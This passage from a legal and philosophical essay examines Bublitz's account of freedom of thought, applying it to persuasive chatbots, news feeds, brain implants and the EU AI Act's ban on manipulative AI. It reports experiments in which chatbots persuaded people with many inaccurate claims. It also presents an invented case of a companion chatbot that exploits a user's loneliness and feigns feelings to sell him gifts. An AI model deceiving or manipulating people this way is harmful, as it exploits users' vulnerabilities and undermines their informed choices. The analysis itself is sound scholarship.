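These results fit poorly with Bublitz's criteria. The chatbot uses words, appeals to reasons and doesn't need to know anyone's private weaknesses, so it resembles the honest headphone seller more than the hidden image. But nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. None of the criteria he listed in the interview concerns truth, yet someone who reasons well from false premises still ends up misled.

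He could answer that deception takes away control, because a person with the wrong facts cannot control where her reasoning leads. He could also say that a very large number of claims exploits the limits of human attention. Both answers are reasonable, but they would apply equally to politicians and campaigners, who also make many inaccurate claims and whose speech he especially wants to protect.

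It is uncertain how often chatbots would have such effects outside an experiment. The participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. But the experiments did not include models released after May 2025, and the larger models they did include tended to be more persuasive when the training method stayed the same.

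The evidence on personalisation is also mixed. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) contrasts the British result with another experiment, in which a personalised version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans. Chatbots can also change behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, which would make it easier to call some of these influences severe.

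### Feeds that select

A recommender system uses past behaviour to predict what will hold each user's attention, and need not argue for anything. ODIHR objects that platforms design these systems to increase engagement or purchases, and give less weight to accuracy and diversity. Users can still decide whether to engage with a post, but have limited control over which posts they see and may not realise that their friends see different ones. ODIHR also argues that platforms exploit the need to belong and the tendency to divide people into "us" and "them", while maintaining an illusion of choice. Leaving is difficult when a group shares important information on only one platform.

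ODIHR also raises two concerns unrelated to persuasion. People who know they are being watched may avoid certain subjects, as some internet users did after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance. And because posts remain online, others can hold a person's past thoughts against her, which may make it harder for her to change. On the second point, ODIHR draws on Charles Malik, the main figure in Bublitz's history of Article 18, who saw a "right to become" as the essence of freedom.

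The brief is careful to say that freedom of thought does not make anyone immune to everyday persuasion, and that researchers disagree about whether social media create echo chambers, in which people meet only views like their own. It is less careful when it says that AI-driven advertising is becoming more effective. Bublitz praised the brief in the same month he shared the meta-analysis, which found almost no effect for one prominent form of such advertising.

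By Bublitz's criteria, a feed is an indirect influence, and any single post may be harmless. The user sees the posts but not how the system chose them or what it left out. The company's aim is usually to keep her attention, so a feed could change her politics without anyone intending it. Bublitz and Merkel's right might still cover this, since it prohibits exploiting mental weaknesses and does not obviously require an intention to produce a particular belief. Severity is harder to establish, because a feed works through thousands of small influences over months or years and Bublitz's criteria include no method for adding them up.

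### How other scholars extend the idea

Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, argue that online manipulation interferes with freedom of thought when it affects someone's mental autonomy in a "sufficiently global manner". To decide this, they consider how long the influence lasted and how often it occurred. They also ask whether the influence or its source was hidden, and whether the target was vulnerable or at a disadvantage in information or power. Lastly, they ask whether the influence targeted a sufficiently serious and important type of thought, or mental processes linked to core aspects of the person's autonomy in the outside world.

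A feed that secretly promoted one political party to a user every day for a year would probably meet this test. The advert for headphones at three in the morning would probably fail it, because a preference for headphones is not important enough. A single conversation with a political chatbot is harder to classify. Its subject is important, but the chatbot may disclose its purpose and the conversation lasts only a few minutes.

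Keese and Leiser's test is more specific than anything Bublitz has proposed for online influence. They depart from him by judging the importance of a thought with the European Court of Human Rights' formula about cogency and seriousness, which Bublitz would reserve for outward conduct.

Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, applies mental self-determination to AI. His main concern is the "hypernudge", a term from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. An ordinary nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts the salad in front of the dessert. In a hypernudge, software observes how a user responds, updates its profile of her, uses the profile to change what she sees, and repeats the process. Faraoni considers this manipulative when it is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how she makes decisions.

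He argues that the rights to keep, hold and express a thought do not adequately protect the process of creating one. New technology has led lawyers to recognise new rights before. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy in 1890 in response to instantaneous photography and intrusive newspapers. In 1983, Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to control information about oneself. Faraoni thinks a right to mental self-determination is now needed because of AI.

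Faraoni notes that Bublitz discussed this right mainly in connection with drugs and devices that enhance the mind, although Bublitz and Merkel had also included an online store's subliminal images. Faraoni goes further by tailoring the right to AI and calling for it to be recognized as a new right. Bublitz now opposes that strategy, and would presumably say that freedom of thought already protects the creation of thoughts.

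Faraoni's case also depends on how accurately software can profile users. He writes that AI can build an extremely accurate profile of a user's biases, but his support for the danger is mainly theoretical work and expressions of concern from international bodies. The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt such accuracy, although it measured how well software predicts personality, not biases. A system that tries many layouts and keeps whichever works might not need an accurate profile.

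In *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, Rinaldi (2026) is concerned about sustained, personalised dialogue with political chatbots that appear neutral while they shape how a person reasons and what she pays attention to. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do not settle how serious this is, because they tested short conversations in which the model argued for a fixed position.

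Rinaldi argues that Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees freedom of thought, has in practice protected only settled religious and philosophical beliefs. He wants courts to protect the process by which people form beliefs too. He would use the freedom to hold opinions under Article 10 to cover the stage between private deliberation and public expression. Bublitz also wants to protect thinking itself, but Rinaldi adds a detailed proposal for the Convention and for one type of AI system. Rinaldi would also use the two rights to restrain governments when they respond to manipulation. A state that required chatbots to give only officially approved answers about politics would presumably face the same scrutiny as a company that secretly favoured one party.

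## What laws does he propose, and what does he make of the EU's ban on manipulative AI?

Bublitz wants legislatures to forbid nearly all brain interventions without consent, and he thinks severe interference with another person's mind may need to become a crime. He also wants companies to test non-medical brain implants for mental side effects before they may sell them. He has not proposed a law specifically on persuasion by AI. His remarks on the EU's ban on manipulative AI are brief and mostly about brain technology.

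He addresses these proposals to governments because human rights law binds states. A state must respect a right in its own conduct, protect people from others who threaten it, and take steps to fulfil it. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) write in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* that meeting these duties "requires regulatory efforts". Courts may wait years for a suitable case, so Bublitz also wants bodies such as the UN to publish non-binding guidance that national legislatures can follow.

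### A crime against minds

In 2014 Bublitz and Merkel proposed the elements of a new offence that would punish severe interventions into other people's minds. The offence would enforce the right to mental self-determination, so it would cover interventions that undermine a person's control over her own mind or exploit an existing weakness. They also wanted to protect people's interest in an authentic personality, but left each person to decide what that means for her. A judge would presumably consider only how someone else produced a new desire in the victim, not whether the desire suits her.

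Civil damages would be a milder remedy, but Bublitz and Merkel doubted that damages would deter anyone. The broadest claim they found was the American tort of emotional distress, which lets people sue for purely mental suffering. They did not think European countries could simply import American tort law. Even if they could, the customer in their appetite stimulant example is content and has suffered no distress.

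This is a good argument against relying on compensation, but it doesn't follow that only criminal law would work, because a regulator can fine a company whether or not any customer has lost money. Even Douglas and Forsberg, who defend a similar right, took no view on whether it should be protected by a criminal offence or a specific civil wrong.

Bublitz and Merkel found models for their offence in European debates about religious sects. The French criminal code punishes the fraudulent abuse of someone's ignorance or weakness. In the version they cited, the victim could be a minor, someone vulnerable through age or illness, or someone in a state of psychological subjection, and the offender had to lead the victim to do something that seriously harmed the victim. In 1999, a Swiss commission proposed punishing anyone who repeatedly and systematically acts on another person to impair her capacity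 for autonomous judgement or make her dependent. A Swedish commission wanted to criminalise "improper influence", which it expected would protect personal integrity and benefit serious religious practitioners.

These texts show that lawmakers can criminalize manipulation without mentioning drugs or electrodes, but the texts are less helpful for software. The French offence requires serious harm, so it would not cover the contented customer whom Bublitz and Merkel wanted to protect. The Swiss wording might cover a companion chatbot designed to make users dependent, but not a news feed whose designers only wanted more clicks. Scholars of religion have also long disputed the brainwashing theories behind the alarm about sects.

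### Red lines and a moratorium

Bublitz's later proposals mostly concern brain technology. In a 2024 article, "Banning Biometric Mind Reading", he argued for criminalising "mind probing". In his 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, he said nobody may reveal or change another person's thoughts without consent, even if that complicates police work. He was more tentative about criminal law than he and Merkel had been, saying only that new offences for severe interference "might" be necessary. One of his reasons for singling out brain technology, quoted by Ligthart, is that it can give "a sometimes-unprecedented degree of control over another person".

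Bublitz published his most detailed proposal with five co-authors in October 2025. They called for a moratorium on selling brain implants for non-medical purposes and a ban on such implants for children. They saw no pressing social need for these products. Companies such as Neuralink and Synchron were testing implants in people with disabilities at the time, and Neuralink had said it eventually wanted to offer them to the general population.

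The moratorium would last at least until researchers had developed a "Mental Impact Assessment" and regulators were ready to apply it. The assessment would test how a device affects thought and feeling under realistic conditions, including subtle effects that ordinary clinical trials may miss. Researchers might, for example, interview users in depth about their experience. Regulators would keep monitoring the device after it went on sale, because some effects appear only when large numbers of people use it. Since the cost of testing could drive out small companies, Bublitz and colleagues suggested public funding.

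They wanted testing before sale because lawsuits come too late. School boards in Ontario were suing social media companies, alleging that the companies had negligently designed their platforms for compulsive use. Such cases take years, set consumers against very rich companies, and begin only after the harm is done, possibly to millions of people. Smartphones also showed the need for early testing, because they spread before anyone understood their effects on the mind and are now hard to restrict.

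This reasoning applies equally to companion chatbots. Bublitz and colleagues wrote that the assessment "might be expanded to other digital technologies", but they did not work out how. One difficulty is that a company can change a chatbot's behaviour from week to week, so a test of last month's version may reveal little about the current one.

Bublitz also warns against regulating out of fear. In the interview he complained that sensational headlines distort the risks, and noted that nearly half of all people will develop a brain disorder, which neurotechnology might relieve. The moratorium paper gives an example of how regulation can go wrong. In 2022 the EU placed non-medical brain stimulators that work from outside the skull in its highest risk class for medical devices. The rule also covered research devices, and neuroscientists protested fiercely.

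He proposes regulating non-medical products strictly and encouraging medical ones. The two are harder to separate for chatbots, because people may use the same companion app for amusement and for relief from depression.

### The EU's ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with AI persuasion much more directly than anything Bublitz has drafted. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the article has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers a system only if it meets every condition. The European Commission published guidelines on the ban on 4 February 2025, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the article's meaning. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains how the Commission interprets the conditions.

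The ban applies only if someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. It covers both the company that provides the system and the business that deploys it.

For the ban to apply, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work below the threshold of awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice or a message masked by other sounds. Manipulative techniques, as the Commission understands them, exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. A person may notice such a technique and still be unable to resist it. Despite the word "purposefully", the company need not intend any harm. The ban does not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable steps to prevent it. The Commission also exempts generative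 AI that misleads people through "hallucinations", provided the company has warned users about them.

The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. EU consumer law has a similar test, based on whether a practice is likely to influence the average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer may be a poor guide when a system tailors its messages to one person.

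Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, scale, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Counting cumulative effects would help with news feeds, where Bublitz's criteria fall short.

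These conditions leave most persuasion outside the ban. A system may appeal to people's emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. The Commission's example of acceptable influence is a music service that detects a listener's mood and recommends matching songs, while avoiding too much depressing material. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that profiling voters to target them could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

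### Bublitz's comments on the Act

In the interview, Bublitz said that the EU "struggled" in the AI Act to separate persuasion from undue influence. He offered this as an example of how hard the distinction is and did not suggest better wording. The drafting history supports him. The Commission's first proposal banned only subliminal techniques intended to change behaviour. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to unintended effects. The final text still does not define "subliminal" or "manipulative".

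His other comments concern brain technology. In *Implications of the novel EU AI Act for neurotechnologies*, Bublitz, Molnár-Gábor and Soekadar (2024) gave an overview of the provisions that apply to neurotechnology research and practice. Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, cites them for the point that the Act does not regulate brain devices directly but generally applies to the AI systems that assist them. A stimulator that uses machine learning to adjust its current would therefore fall under the Act, while one that follows a fixed programme would not. Yet the wearer may have no more control over the fixed programme than over the adaptive one, and Bublitz cares most about control.

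In a May 2025 post, Bublitz observed that the Commission's guidelines suggest brain stimulation might count as a "subliminal technique", which would bring it under Article 5. Bublitz distinguishes direct from indirect interventions, but the Act would then treat an electric current and a flashed image alike. It would also be more lenient towards brain stimulation than his default ban, because a regulator would have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, whereas his ban requires only that the person did not consent.

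In *Playing with the Brain*, Chaudhuri (2025) interprets Article 5(1)(a) as expressing the absolute protection of the forum internum. He points out that a user's consent does not lift the ban, except for medical treatment. This makes the Act stricter on consent than Bublitz's default rule. But the ban's harm condition counts against Chaudhuri's interpretation, because an absolute right would forbid tampering with another person's thoughts even if no harm followed. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the Commission links the ban to human dignity and wants to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools".

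### Illustration: a companion chatbot that sells

In an invented case, a man of forty-five lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot every evening. The operator's software has detected that he spends more just after he mentions feeling lonely. At those moments the chatbot tells him it would feel closer to him if he bought it a virtual gift. In six months he spends €6,000, most of it borrowed.

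The operator is clearly using an AI system. Its messages are manipulative in the Commission's sense because they exploit the man's loneliness, though they are not subliminal, since he reads every word. They may also be deceptive, if the operator has no reason to think the chatbot feels anything. The operator could not defend itself just by showing that the man knew he was talking to a machine, because the ban covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

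A regulator would next need evidence that the man would not have bought the gifts otherwise. It could compare his spending with that of similar users who received the same offers at random times. A debt of €6,000 is probably significant harm, and the messages plausibly caused it, so the ban would probably apply.

Now suppose that he earns a good salary and spends €15 a month. The technique is the same, but the financial harm is trivial. Article 5(1)(a) would then apply only if the chatbot harmed him in some other way, for example by making him so dependent on it that his mental health suffered. Article 5(1)(b), which bans the exploitation of vulnerable people, would not help him either, because it also requires significant harm and covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, not loneliness by itself. One of the Commission's examples is a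 therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The EU's data protection law, which requires companies to process personal data fairly, might protect him better.

By Bublitz's criteria, which do not include harm, the €15 version is as suspect as the €6,000 one, because in both the operator exploits a weakness and hides why the offer arrives when it does. But the criminal offence he and Merkel proposed would cover only severe interventions, and prompting a small monthly purchase may not qualify.

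The Act and Bublitz's approach differ most when an influence greatly changes someone's mind but does little measurable damage. Suppose the chatbot spent a year quietly changing the man's politics, and he was happy with his new opinions. Bublitz could treat this as a severe interference with thought. The Commission accepts that subliminal techniques may act on opinions as well as decisions, but a regulator would struggle to identify any significant harm.

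### Is the evidence good enough for a ban?

Some critics think the ban responds to an imaginary danger. In *EU’s AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, a 2022 article on the draft, Grady traces the fear to James Vicary, who claimed in 1957 that a hidden message in a film had raised popcorn sales by 57%. The experiment was a hoax. Grady cites a 2004 meta-analysis that found no statistically significant effect of subliminal techniques, and later research that found they at best prompted people to do what they already intended. He also argues that perception varies too much between people for any regulator to set a universal threshold. He would have companies disclose such techniques where they can, and would classify undisclosed ones as high-risk, so that companies could still sell systems that use them after an assessment and under continued monitoring.

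This objection is stronger against the draft than against the final Act, which also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all its conditions are met, so it does not ban a hidden image that is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour. Grady fears losing useful products such as a wearable device that reduces hunger with vibrations too faint to feel, almost the reverse of Bublitz and Merkel's appetite stimulant. If someone buys the device to lose weight and it works safely, it does not meet the Act's harm condition, and Bublitz would have no objection because the user has consented. Grady is still right that vague terms may deter developers, who have to guess what a regulator will consider significant.

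Bublitz and his co-authors on the moratorium paper accept that the evidence on many effects of digital technology is inconclusive. They see this as a reason for precaution, because people cannot make informed choices about effects that nobody understands. Their argument is a good reason to test new products but a weaker one to ban subliminal images, which researchers have studied for decades and found little evidence of an effect. Brain stimulation is a separate matter because it does not depend on the senses.

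Research on chatbots suggests that the ban may also be too narrow. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models persuaded people most effectively by making a large number of factual claims, many of them inaccurate. A company that warned its users about such errors might well stay within the law.
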